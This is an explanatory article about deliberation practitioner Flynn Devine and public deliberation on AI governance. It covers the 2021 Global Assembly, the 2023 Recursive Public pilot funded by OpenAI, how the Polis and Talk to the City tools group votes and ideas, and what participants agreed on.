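# Flynn Devine and public deliberation on AI governance

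## Flynn Devine's career and its roots in citizens' assemblies

Flynn Devine is a public deliberation practitioner who came to AI from citizens' assemblies and works on how ordinary people might take part in decisions about it. Devine is the first-named author of the report on the Recursive Public, a 2023 pilot of public deliberation on AI. OpenAI paid for the pilot, and three organisations ran it: vTaiwan, a volunteer-run consultation process in Taiwan; Chatham House, a policy institute in London; and the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research group. Devine later co-wrote the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for how much decision-making power a company or regulator has given to a democratic process.

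Devine's work matters because AI companies still settle most questions about their systems' behaviour on their own. Several have tried asking the public. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024) lists experiments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and calls these early steps "clearly imperfect". Whoever designs such an exercise has to decide who takes part, what they read, how long they talk and what happens to their answer. People were debating these choices well before anyone applied public deliberation to AI, and Devine is one of those who brought the older practice to the field.

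Deliberation, in this field, means structured discussion in which people weigh information and each other's reasons before reaching a judgment, whereas an opinion poll records what they already think. *Before the assembly*, part of DemocracyNext's guide for organisers, lists requirements that include enough time to learn, a wide range of evidence, skilled facilitation and the chance to question speakers, some of whom the participants choose. The guide also recommends pay and help with childcare, since otherwise only people who can afford to attend will turn up.

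A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to reflect a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Selection by lottery is called sortition. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and gender, because with only a hundred seats chance alone can produce a lopsided group, and people who accept an invitation differ from people who ignore it. The members have no mandate. The case for listening to them is that if a fair sample of the public reaches a view after hearing the evidence, much of the public might have reached it too under the same conditions.

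### The Global Assembly

Devine's earliest role with a clear date was at the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, a citizens' assembly that civil-society groups ran in 2021 with support from the UN and the British government. In their 2023 grant proposal for the Recursive Public, vTaiwan and Chatham House describe Devine as a founding team member and the assembly as the first global one.

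There is no list of everyone in the world, so the organisers first chose places by lottery. A community organisation near each chosen point then recruited possible members. The organisers stratified this pool by age, gender, education and views on climate change (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, dates the selection of the 100 members to 27 September 2021. The recruitment step seems to be a weakness in this design, because a local organisation can only bring in people it can reach and persuade, and stratifying afterwards corrects only for measured traits.

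According to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, 100 members started on 7 October and 98 finished on 18 December, after 20 online sessions totalling 68 hours. Everyone met in plenary on Saturdays. On weekdays they met in groups of four to six people from different cultures but nearby time zones, each with its own facilitator and notetaker. Speakers paused after every sentence or two so that interpreters could keep up, which must have taken a good part of the 68 hours. Expert speakers presented evidence, then "witnesses" offered a particular interpretation of it or described their lived experience. Notetakers put members' contributions on shared boards that translated text automatically, and editors sorted the groups' output into streams of agreement for the whole assembly to judge. Software later did part of that sorting in the Recursive Public.

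The members' main product was a declaration on how humanity should respond to the crisis. According to a note to the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021), members validated an interim text on 30 October, a little over three weeks into the process, and presented it on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The interim text got a dedicated event there, with speeches by Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, and Laurence Tubiana, an architect of the Paris climate agreement. Members were still deliberating at that point, and they approved the final text on 18 December, after the conference had ended. The Global Assembly's executive summary adds that they approved it by majority vote.

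Alongside this core assembly, anyone anywhere could hold a community assembly using the same learning materials and a do-it-yourself toolkit. More than 370 people registered to run one. The Global Assembly's *Community Assemblies* reports at least 1,300 participants in 41 countries and 13 languages. Only a few hosts sent in data, so the true figure could be much higher, and it is not known how carefully the groups deliberated. Because the core assembly's members were chosen by lottery, it had a claim to reflect the world's population. Community assemblies gave everyone else a way to take part, but their participants selected themselves.

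### What the evaluators found

Sixteen researchers studied the Global Assembly using interviews, surveys of members and recordings of breakout rooms. The University of Canberra published their report, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023). The Global Assembly describes the team as external, but Nicole Curato, the lead author, had chaired the assembly's advisory committee on governance and participation. The team declared no conflict of interest, and the report discloses her role. Still, a reader might give the report's praise slightly less weight than its criticism.

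In the foreword, the political theorist John Dryzek, who had proposed a global citizens' assembly years earlier, picks out the evaluators' main criticisms. Some members understood their task as learning rather than deliberating. This is a basic problem for the method, because a person who thinks they are attending a course has little reason to challenge the material or press a disagreement with another member. Unequal internet access, the use of English as the common language, and life in war zones or high-crime areas also made it harder for some members to take part.

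The evaluators also found "Diverse backgrounds, limited discourses". The members came from widely varied backgrounds, but few real challenges to mainstream thinking about sustainability appeared in the proceedings. Sortition can balance an assembly by age, education and even attitudes to climate change without bringing in the full range of arguments. This complicates planning an assembly on AI, because disagreements about AI, such as whether to build certain systems at all, may not match any trait recorded in a census.

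Curato and her co-authors say the assembly took "significant first steps" towards becoming an actor in global climate governance by connecting with an existing institution, COP26, a process they call docking. They also report concrete effects on members' everyday lives. Neither finding shows that governments negotiated differently because of the declaration. Six of the evaluators, including Conway-Lamb and Chalaye, returned to the question of impact in a journal article. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* treats influence as dependent on the links between an assembly and the wider system of climate governance, and its subtitle refers to the "challenges" of making those links.

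Dryzek defends the assembly by comparing it with the alternatives. He considers the UN's own citizen consultations on the Sustainable Development Goals haphazard and largely without consequence, and global civil society valuable but demographically unrepresentative. By comparison, the assembly "has a lot going for it". That seems fair and supports trying again, but it leaves open whether a better-run assembly would have more effect without a firm link to a decision-maker.

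Devine's exact role in the assembly is unclear. He is the fifth of sixteen authors on the assembly's own report, published in 2022, but the names after the first two are alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate what he contributed. The organisers attribute the report to the core delivery team, which carried out the assembly. That team combined members of the Central Circle, a group of ten who represented the founding organisations and handled strategy, with other people. Devine's authorship therefore makes it likely that he belonged to the delivery team, but it doesn't show whether he also sat in the Central Circle or which tasks he took on. Curato and her co-authors also thank him among the practitioners who commented on their first draft, so he knew the criticisms by the time he turned to AI.

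Others have since proposed the same two-part design for AI. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several options for involving citizens in AI governance, including an independent transnational assembly chosen by lottery, with self-organised community assemblies around it. Devine came to AI governance through online tools instead.

### The move to AI in 2023

By mid-2023, according to the grant proposal, Devine's speciality "has historically been citizens' assemblies, with a recent shift to online deliberation". Under the proposal, the Recursive Public would start in July, and each team member would spend between a fifth and a half of full-time hours on it alongside other work. This part-time work helps explain why Devine's affiliation varies between documents from that year.

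The speaker list for OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), posted on 29 November, lists Devine as an independent researcher. The event was a demonstration day for projects the company had funded. Also in November, Devine spoke at an online seminar on collective intelligence and AI. Maria Luciano of Connected by Data, who attended, describes him in *Collective intelligence and AI governance* as an OpenAI grantee presenting the Recursive Public. In December his name appeared on a long joint paper, which gave his affiliation as the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit.

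*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) is the most ambitious document with Devine's name on it from this period. In it, Konya, Turan and colleagues argue that the most powerful systems, whether governments, firms or future AI, should act on the "will of humanity". They define this as the full set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures, the ones that determine what people voluntarily do. They propose to represent it as a matrix with one row per person and to use deliberative technology to estimate the entries. Somebody would still have to choose a rule for combining the rows when people want incompatible things, and they say they take no firm position on the right rule. A citizens' assembly faces the same difficulty on a small scale and deals with it by having a hundred people talk until they can vote on a text.

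Devine is sixth of eight named authors, and nothing in the paper identifies a passage as his, so its claims can only be attributed to the group. The paper is more useful as evidence of whom he was in contact with. It grew out of a discussion forum that met about every two weeks for seven months from March 2023. Besides the authors, participants included Colin Megill, co-founder of Polis, the opinion-mapping tool that the Recursive Public would use; Saffron Huang, co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project; and Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who ran OpenAI's grant programme. The pilot's toolmaker, funder and grantee were therefore talking regularly in the year it took place. That is unsurprising in such a young field, but it is a reason to look for outside assessment of the results.

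### The link with the Collective Intelligence Project

At the November seminar Devine also presented findings from a study that the Collective Intelligence Project had run with OpenAI. It was one of the nonprofit's "alignment assemblies", exercises meant to connect public input to decisions about AI. For the study, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the organisers recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the national population on age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants chose between pairs of endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe for the public, and they could add endings of their own. Software ranked the resulting 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, by their ratio of wins to losses.

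All five of the top statements came from participants. The highest-scoring statement, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, and should not rely too much on something they do not understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. The categories that named a specific kind of risk all ranked lower, and misuse was the highest of them. Devine's main point at the seminar was therefore that people cared more about good governance than about any particular danger.

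The reliability of this result depends on how the statements were sorted and worded. The organisers drew up the categories, and two of the top three contain only five statements each. The lowest-ranked statement, with a score of 20, was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild", which few people would choose over almost any alternative. But the third-lowest, at 35, was that AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons. Participants rejected both extremes, so this sample wanted regulation only in a moderate form. Luciano linked the result to distrust of how private companies govern themselves. That may be right, but a ranking of statements doesn't show people's reasons for their choices.

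Participants in the study chose between sentences on a screen without discussing them, so it was also not deliberation in the sense used in Devine's earlier work. Only six later joined a roundtable with OpenAI, which had agreed in advance to attend and to respond to the report. In its response, the company accepted that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation, and otherwise pointed mainly to work it was already doing.

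Little is documented about Devine's formal position at the Collective Intelligence Project. The December 2023 byline gives the affiliation but no job title or dates. The risk study appeared under the organisation's name and does not credit Devine. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the organisation's announcement of the alignment assemblies, lists a team of five other people. Neither the organisation's September 2025 team page nor its December 2026 page includes Devine. The grant proposal describes the Recursive Public as both complementing and contrasting with the nonprofit's assemblies in Taiwan, which suggests that the assemblies were a separate group's project. A short or part-time engagement around the end of 2023 would fit all of this. The documents do not support calling Devine a founder of the organisation, a long-term member of its staff or an author of its study.

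### Since 2024

The November 2024 workshop paper that introduced the Democracy Levels, by Aviv Ovadya and seven co-authors, gives Devine's affiliation as Boundary Object Studio, as does the 2025 paper that developed the framework. By April 2026 Devine was on the team list of the AI & Democracy Foundation, a California nonprofit that Ovadya leads. The list gives a title only for Ovadya, so Devine's duties there are not public. Five of the 2024 paper's eight authors are on the list, including Andrew Konya, the lead author of the paper on the will of humanity. Only three of those five gave the foundation as their affiliation in the workshop paper, which puts Devine's and Konya's arrival in the following year and a half.

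The foundation focuses on representative deliberation, especially citizens' assemblies, as a way to make decisions that politicians and companies have poor incentives to make well. It works on supplying these processes and on persuading institutions to adopt them. For Devine, this is partly a return to the methods of 2021, but AI companies are now among the institutions that would have to listen.

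## The case for continuous deliberation and the design of the Recursive Public

Most deliberative exercises, including the Global Assembly, put one issue to one group for a fixed period and produce one output. This is usually a government decision, though the Global Assembly produced a declaration. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach "monolithic". It works for a question that stays roughly the same while people study it, but AI may change in that time. A panel on one kind of system could report after companies have moved on to another, and by then different people might be most affected.

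### Recursion and the four requirements

At the November 2023 seminar, according to Luciano, Devine called for participation that "can move at the same pace as technology and societal norms". He proposed recursion, meaning that the results of one deliberation or decision would feed into later ones, across several communities. The proposal had four parts. Organisers would keep asking which issues matter and take up new ones as they arose. They would link separate deliberations into chains, so that far more people could take part than fit in one room. Conversations would have no fixed end, and each result would go into the next round. Organisers would also write up the results differently for each audience, since developers and regulators need different things. The pilot report lists the same four parts in almost the same words, so they were the team's shared position and not only Devine's.

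A deliberation with no end point gives decision-makers nothing definite to act on. In their grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House therefore planned two "snapshots", reports on where participants agreed, where they were divided and which new issues had come up. The first, planned for 6 October 2023, would go to OpenAI, the public and the participants, who could then change their minds. The second was planned for 24 November.

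Other projects that OpenAI funded in the same year offer some support for repeating deliberations. In OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee report that many teams found public views changing often, even from day to day. In one project, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that the policy they chose should be updated regularly. But people may change their views overnight because they haven't thought about them much, in which case a longer deliberation would help more than a repeated one. Eloundou and Lee want a process thorough enough to find people's stable values and frequent enough to detect real change.

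Recursion is the first of four requirements that Devine and his co-authors set for democratic governance of AI. The second is participation by many kinds of people, including representative samples, officials, developers, civil society and the communities most affected. The third is power over the agenda, because these groups have different priorities. Technical experts may care most about the safety of advanced models, defence officials about misuse, and civil-society groups about facial recognition. The fourth is technology that works at scale. It follows largely from the other three, since many communities talking for years would produce more text than any staff could read. The team's answer was to have AI condense each conversation for use in the next.

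The project's name comes from the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, whom vTaiwan and Chatham House cite in the proposal. In 2008 Kelty described free-software programmers as a recursive public because they maintain and can change the tools and licences that make their community possible. The pilot's participants had much less control. They could add statements for others to vote on, but the team chose the software, wrote the opening statements and moderated the rest.

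### The grant and the team

OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme in May 2023. The programme received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts picked ten teams to receive $100,000 each. The teams described their methods on "process cards", a standard format developed by Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to the programme. Ovadya said at OpenAI's demonstration day that companies needed such descriptions to see where a process could fit into their decision-making.

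vTaiwan and Chatham House proposed spending about 80% of the money on the technology and facilitation team, 15% on events and publication, and 5% on digital infrastructure, which left nothing to pay participants.

The report has seven named authors. Devine had experience with citizens' assemblies. Alex Krasodomski-Jones worked on new models of digital governance at Chatham House and had led the design of a network for collective deliberation inside the British government. Carl Miller, a writer and journalist, had co-founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media at Demos, a British think tank. Shu Yang Lin was an early contributor to vTaiwan and co-founded PDIS, a digital innovation unit in Taiwan's government. Jia-Wei "Peter" Cui also came from vTaiwan and g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), the community of civic-minded programmers behind it. The report doesn't specify what Bruno Marnette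 and Rowan Wilkinson did. The proposal doesn't mention the AI Objectives Institute, which supplied one of the two main analysis tools, so the institute probably joined later.

### What vTaiwan did about Uber

vTaiwan began after the Sunflower Movement, a wave of mass protests in Taiwan in 2014, when the government asked g0v to create a consultation process for national use. Its best-known case is Uber. According to Audrey Tang, a g0v contributor who later became Taiwan's digital minister, vTaiwan's legitimacy had depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing, and this did not work for Uber.

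In the summer of 2015 g0v ran a four-week online survey on Polis, where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. According to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, the points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting on 27 August with Uber, the relevant ministries, Taipei's largest taxi operator and a drivers' association.

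*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the tool's developers, analyses the votes and reports close to 2,000 participants, though Shareable gives 3,000. The voters split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. The wording of statements mattered a lot. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A pollster with a fixed list of questions might have asked only about the drivers' manners.

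The participants' agreement did not settle the dispute. Tang lists the agreed conditions as paying taxes, displaying registration and providing proof of insurance, and said at the time that UberX, Uber's low-cost service, had not yet met them. FPRI's *Uber’s Taiwan Trauma* (2017) describes lawsuits and publicity campaigns on both sides. When the transport ministry later drafted tighter rules, Uber complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had shut platforms and drivers out of the consultation. By Tang's account, Uber eventually registered as a taxi fleet that does not undercut metered fares, and taxis gained the right to raise prices when demand is high. This is close to what participants wanted in 2015, but it came after years of litigation and ordinary rule-making, so it is hard to say how much of it that year's consultation caused.

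Even so, officials with some power over the outcome took part in vTaiwan's discussions. *vTaiwan*, by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, describes participation as mandatory for staff of the agencies that could change the policy in question. It also describes PDIS as running the process, whereas Devine and colleagues call vTaiwan a civil-society community.

### The pilot's six steps

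Devine and colleagues describe their adaptation in six steps:

1. The team recruited an international group, a youth group and a group in Taiwan.
2. Participants used Polis to suggest and vote on priorities for AI governance.
3. Analysts and AI tools summarised the priorities.
4. Contentious topics went to a second, narrower deliberation, which the team called a "deep dive".
5. Analysts and AI tools summarised the points of agreement and disagreement.
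6. The team compiled the results for OpenAI, for the participants and for the public.

The team recruited through a website, social media, newsletters and professional contacts, and reached young people through a network at Chatham House. It did not use sortition. The team wanted to hear from each relevant group, as vTaiwan had in 2015 with taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers. This approach can bring out a wide range of arguments, but it can't show how common each view is in the population. The recruitment notice from vTaiwan and Chatham House said that deliberations would be in English, which had already been an obstacle for some members of the Global Assembly.

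mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), a summary of a talk by Lin, gives the broad opening question as "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?" The deep dive covered which principles should guide AI on topics where human rights meet local cultural or legal differences, such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, and whether AI's answers should vary by place. The team prepared learning material for this round with help from experts.

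The design calls for the first round to produce the topic for the second, but this did not happen in the pilot. The deep-dive question is word for word the one in the grant proposal, where the team said it came from OpenAI, so they had chosen it before anyone voted on an agenda. The rounds also had different participants, with the international group setting the agenda and the youth and Taiwanese groups discussing the deep-dive question. The pilot therefore tried the two kinds of deliberation separately and did not test the link between them that makes the design recursive.

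The team acknowledge two other departures from vTaiwan. Only the Taiwanese track included a face-to-face meeting, where about 40 people built on the online results. More importantly, nobody with power over the outcome had to respond. In Taiwan a consultation could lead to legislation, but the pilot's results went to OpenAI as advice. In their proposal, the team had anticipated that the lack of a government-mandated outcome might discourage people from taking part, and they planned to emphasise the work's potential impact when recruiting. In the final report they call for future deliberations to be clearly connected to outcomes that matter to participants.

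### Grouping people and grouping ideas

The pilot used two tools to make sense of what participants wrote. Polis groups people by how they vote, regardless of what the statements mean. As Small and colleagues explain, the software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If someone has not seen a statement, it enters the average vote on that statement. It drops people who voted fewer than seven times.

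Polis then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. It keeps the top two, which gives each person a position on a flat map. Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people with few votes towards the middle, so the software moves them back out by a factor of $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. Finally, it sorts people into two to five groups, choosing the number that best keeps similar voters together and different voters apart.

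Talk to the City, the AI Objectives Institute's tool, uses a language model to extract the main arguments from what people wrote. It turns each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and then groups arguments that lie close together. A language model drafts a label and summary for each group.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose six people vote on four statements:

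| Statement | Ana, Ben and Carla | Dev, Ed and Fay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The law should make AI firms pay for people's data. | Agree | Disagree |
| 2. AI firms should tell people when they use their data. | Agree | Agree |
| 3. The law should cap the electricity data centres use. | Agree | Disagree |
| 4. AI firms should publish how much electricity they use. | Agree | Agree |

The Polis method puts Ana, Ben and Carla in one group and Dev, Ed and Fay in another, because they split over legal limits. Statements 2 and 4 have no effect on the map, since everyone voted the same way. Talk to the City would probably put statements 1 and 2 together as ideas about data, and 3 and 4 as ideas about electricity. (The real Polis would discard all six people for voting too little.)

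Polis also scores each statement on its support across groups. For each group, it divides the number of agree votes plus one by the total number of votes plus two. It then multiplies the groups' results together, so a statement that a smaller group rejects scores low even if a large majority supports it. Statement 2 gets 4/5 in both groups, for a score of 0.64. Statement 1 gets 4/5 in one group and 1/5 in the other, for a score of 0.16.

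The team added Talk to the City because the broad opening question had not divided participants into very distinct groups on Polis. Polis may also have been a poor fit for the task. Small and colleagues warn that it works less well when people need to rank or prioritise options, since an agree vote doesn't show how much someone cares. Asking participants to choose between pairs of statements, as in the Collective Intelligence Project's risk study, would have fitted an agenda-setting question better.

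Talk to the City doesn't solve that problem, because sorting ideas by subject doesn't rank them either. The team also mapped only statements on which at least 75% of voters gave the same answer. This filter removed the statements that divided people most, although the team had hoped the tool would reduce the risk of obscuring minority opinions.

Janet Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, questions whether Polis finds consensus at all. Participants cannot reply to each other, so any agreement is a pattern in their votes rather than something they reached by talking. Connor quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because it saw no substantive connection between the supposed points of consensus. Connor found no other public complaint of this kind. A list of widely supported statements can still be a useful start, but it isn't a compromise that anyone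 has worked out. In the pilot, only the people at the Taiwanese meeting had a chance to go further face to face.

### What automation might cost participants

The team regarded summarising as a bottleneck that AI could remove. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for DemocracyNext, treat summarising as part of what makes deliberation worthwhile. They argue that assemblies build seven capacities, including reasoning, dialogue and the ability to reach a shared judgment, and that these weaken without exercise. They judge a tool by how well people manage once it is taken away. Someone who has trained on an abacus can still do arithmetic without it, but other tools leave people less able than before.

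The web edition, DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, distinguishes three levels by how much practice software takes away from participants. Automatic transcription and translation take away almost none. A first-draft summary takes away some, which may be acceptable if participants can question and revise it. Software that works out what the group thinks removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation. One facilitator said that sorting ideas into themes "is the heart of the process".

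Much of the Recursive Public falls between the second and third levels. Participants wrote statements and voted, and then software and analysts did most of the sorting. As a check, analysts read the Polis results themselves and compared their summaries with those from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The team reports "strong alignment" but gives no measure of it. An analyst also named the groups of ideas on the Talk to the City map, after the tool had proposed nearly identical labels for two of them, one about AI's environmental impact and the other about using AI to protect the environment.

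Such checks are worth having. The *Process Card* (2024) from AI Objectives Institute, which developed Talk to the City, reports that up to 10% of the opinions the tool extracted were redundant or in the wrong category. But when an analyst makes the corrections, participants get no practice in summarizing. For that, they would have to do some of the sorting or revising themselves. The team recommended returning summaries to participants to check their accuracy, which would give them some of that practice.

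The case for automation is strongest where the realistic alternative is no consultation at all. A full citizens' assembly was not a realistic option for all the pilot's participants, who were spread over dozens of countries. Tang says that senior researchers used to take about a month to find the groups of opinion and possible points of agreement in a large discussion, and that Talk to the City can do it automatically. The developers say it usually costs under $10 to analyze about 100 paragraph-long responses.

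The evidence that automation weakens people's capacity to deliberate is also thin so far. Chwalisz and colleagues mostly reason from general principles because, they say, few of these tools have had the necessary testing. They cite an experiment in which ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension lowered people's performance once the help stopped, but those tasks are quite different from discussing policy in a group. One of the four authors, Jorim Theuns, runs Dembrane, a company whose products appear among the paper's favourable examples.

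One of those examples is a map of arguments built from embeddings, much like Talk to the City's, which participants explore themselves. Another is a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which worked in seven languages. Each day, members received AI summaries in their own language, which facilitators had reviewed, as a starting point for further discussion. Something similar would have been possible in the Recursive Public, at least in smaller groups. But the team expected human involvement to shrink. They thought language models could already match or better their analysts' summaries, and that people would hand over more of the work as they came to trust the results.

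## What the Recursive Public pilot found and what it can show

### Who took part

Devine and colleagues count 528 people in the pilot's international cohort, 327 in the youth cohort and 212 in the Taiwanese cohort, a total of 1,067. They also say in the same report that "700+" people took part in the digital consultations, and they don't explain the difference. Many of the 528 may have signed up without ever voting. vTaiwan and Chatham House had proposed giving people a short demographic survey before connecting them to Polis, so the team could have counted them when they took the survey. If everyone in the other two cohorts voted, a total in the 700s leaves about 160 to 260 international voters. That would fit the vote counts the team quotes for the international cohort's most popular statements, none of which received more than 87 agree and disagree votes combined.

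If this explanation is right, the demographic figures describe the people who signed up, and those who voted may have been different. The international cohort came from 52 countries, but 52% of its members were from the UK. About 65% were men, 65% were between 25 and 54 years old, and 52% worked in or around AI. The most common professional backgrounds were academia and education (21%), technology (15%) and non-profit work (10%). Most people rated their experience with AI as about halfway between beginner and expert. The report has no comparable breakdown for the other two cohorts.

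These figures reflect how the team found people. It had no recruitment budget and relied on snowballing, in which contacts pass an invitation to their contacts. The invitation appeared in several newsletters, including those of the Aspen Institute's Rising Leaders programme, the Democracy Network and Effective Altruism London. Many people in the effective altruism movement regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival. In Taiwan the team also approached important stakeholders directly.

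Devine and colleagues conclude that "a significant proportion of the general public" wants to take part in AI governance. The pilot can't support a claim about proportions, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. It does show that a small team with good contacts can interest several hundred volunteers, and that about half of those who signed up internationally worked outside AI.

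### What the international cohort agreed on

The team called a statement a firm consensus if at least 70% of voters agreed with it, and "super-consensual" if at least 90% did.

| Cohort | Question | Statements | 70% or more agreed | 90% or more agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | What should be top of the agenda for AI? | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwan | What principles should guide AI where human rights meet local differences, and should its answers vary by place? | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
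| Youth | Same as Taiwan | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

The international figure is a share of statements, so it depends on what people chose to write. If ten participants each submit a slightly different call for transparency, the group can gain ten consensus statements without agreeing on anything more. The team also gives no minimum number of votes for these counts. With so many statements and perhaps only a couple of hundred voters, some statements may have reached 90% on a handful of votes. For its Talk to the City map, the team required more than five votes per statement, which together with the 75% filter left 250 statements.

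The most popular statements were proposals that few people would oppose. Participants voted 77 to 3 for educating people about the benefits and limitations of generative AI, 75 to 6 for laws to make the use of AI transparent, and 83 to 4 for including civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation. They voted 68 to 5 for considering AI's energy use and physical infrastructure. None of these statements mentions a cost or who should bear it. Two other statements can also count as consensus, but a regulator would struggle to follow both. Participants voted 42 to 4 for less discussion of how to "moralise" AI, yet they broadly agreed that regulation should reflect a range of moral traditions.

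Participants also agreed on some more specific points. They rejected a world government, a single global agency for AI, and the concentration of AI development in one company or state, but they wanted a permanent international forum on regulation. This is more useful than the general support for transparency to a company or government deciding what kind of international body to support, because participants rejected some of the options.

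Devine and colleagues describe the groups of ideas about geopolitics, security and international governance as notably more divisive than those about digital rights or the environment. But because of the map's 75% filter, "divisive" seems to mean only that fewer statements reached 90%. At OpenAI's demonstration day, the team said that people were much more divided over pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and over focusing on existential risk. Recruitment may have contributed to this split, since the invitation went both to people who worry about these risks and to people with other priorities.

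### Whether AI's answers should vary by country

The youth cohort discussed the second question for two days. Devine and colleagues give the votes on four statements:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should differ by country. | 55 | 207 |
| ChatGPT should obey national law even where the country doesn't respect human rights. | 74 | 195 |
| In very religious countries, AI's answers should reflect those traditions. | 144 | 106 |
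| AI should not make decisions in ethical dilemmas. | 102 | 36 |

The team's analysts concluded that about half of the participants supported universal principles and about half wanted AI to adapt to local culture or law. But many participants may have been willing to let AI adapt to local culture as long as it didn't compromise on rights. Leaving out people who passed, 79% rejected different answers on women's rights and 72% rejected obeying laws that violate human rights, while 58% accepted answers that reflect religious traditions. This is only a possible reading, because the report doesn't show whether the same people voted this way on all three statements, but it would be more useful to a developer than an even split.

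The consensus count also leaves out statements that almost everyone rejects, because Devine and colleagues define firm consensus as agreement. The first two statements in the table therefore don't count toward the youth cohort's total of two, even though more than 70% of those who took a side disagreed with each one. For the Talk to the City map, the team had counted strong majorities in either direction. The youth cohort was probably less divided than "2 of 51" suggests.

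### The meeting in Taiwan

The Taiwanese cohort discussed the same question online before about 40 people met face to face. vTaiwan's *9/24 逐字稿整理*, a transcript of the meeting on 24 September 2023, shows how the online results shaped it. By then 188 people had cast more than 4,500 votes, about 24 each, on 30 opening statements written by the organisers and 45 added by participants. The organisers sorted the results into three topics: data and privacy, bias and discrimination, and localisation. Devine and colleagues report that 36 more people joined the online discussion after the meeting. That would bring the total to 224, but their cohort figure is 212, so the team must have taken these counts at different times or in different ways.

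Those present included officials from the digital ministry, someone from the legislature, engineers, academics, and members of groups for Indigenous students, marriage migrants and LGBTQ people. The most divisive of the 75 statements concerned whether AI should refuse to help a comedian write jokes about LGBTQ people. In discussing it, people gave reasons that a vote for or against on Polis would not have recorded. An Indigenous student worried that comedians' large audiences may take a stereotype for fact. A member of g0v opposed refusal because it would also block researchers studying discriminatory speech and because, he said, AI can't tell what a user intends. He wanted a warning instead. A professor added that satire can look crude while criticising prejudice.

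The discussion also showed why some people passed. Thirty-two percent of voters had passed on whether a chatbot in China should exclude politically sensitive keywords. Two people at the meeting, one from a human rights group and one an AI ethics researcher, said they had often passed because their answer depended on conditions or because the issue was too complex for a short statement. Polis records a pass as zero, which can make a complicated opinion look neutral.

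In one case the meeting changed how people understood a statement, which is the kind of correction deliberation is supposed to produce. Someone had written on Polis that AI should not always group "new immigrants" with foreign workers. In Taiwan, "new immigrants" mostly refers to people who moved there to marry. A member of the marriage migrants' group objected that the statement discriminated against migrant workers, who are also new to Taiwan. The group's chair said she held a similar view.

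According to Devine and colleagues, most participants in the meeting wanted new rules on data and privacy, thought AI companies should not decide what counts as bias, and wanted users to be able to switch between localised and general answers. The transcript supports the second point well. Several speakers said that technology companies had no right to judge hate speech or stereotypes, and one cited Facebook's removal of posts that he considered acceptable. But another speaker objected that companies still have a responsibility to prevent their products from harming human rights.

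The evidence for the third point is weaker. One participant, an official at the digital ministry, suggested a switch, and the moderator repeated the idea and asked for responses. Nobody spoke for or against it before the discussion moved on, and there was no vote. People could also comment through an online question tool and shared notes, so there may have been more support than the transcript shows. Even so, "most participants agreed" is a strong description of what the transcript records.

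The best argument for continuing deliberation also came from this meeting. An LGBTQ participant who works in healthcare said that ten years before Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage, an AI that could identify couples from their Twitter posts would have put people at risk, but that ten years after legalisation it might do little harm. He wanted communities to be able to set and revise their own rules for what AI may say, as users of Taiwan's online bulletin boards do. Another academic supported the principle but doubted that it would work for a major language model, because bulletin board rules had grown slowly from small communities, whereas governments and companies would try to influence the model's rules.

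### Whether consensus falls as questions get narrower

Devine and colleagues suggest that people agree on broad questions about AI governance but may disagree about narrower decisions. They cite work by the Collective Intelligence Project with Anthropic that they say shows the same pattern. The idea is plausible, since a general principle can leave out the trade-offs that divide people. The share of firm consensus did fall from 79% on the broad question to 57% and 4% on the other one.

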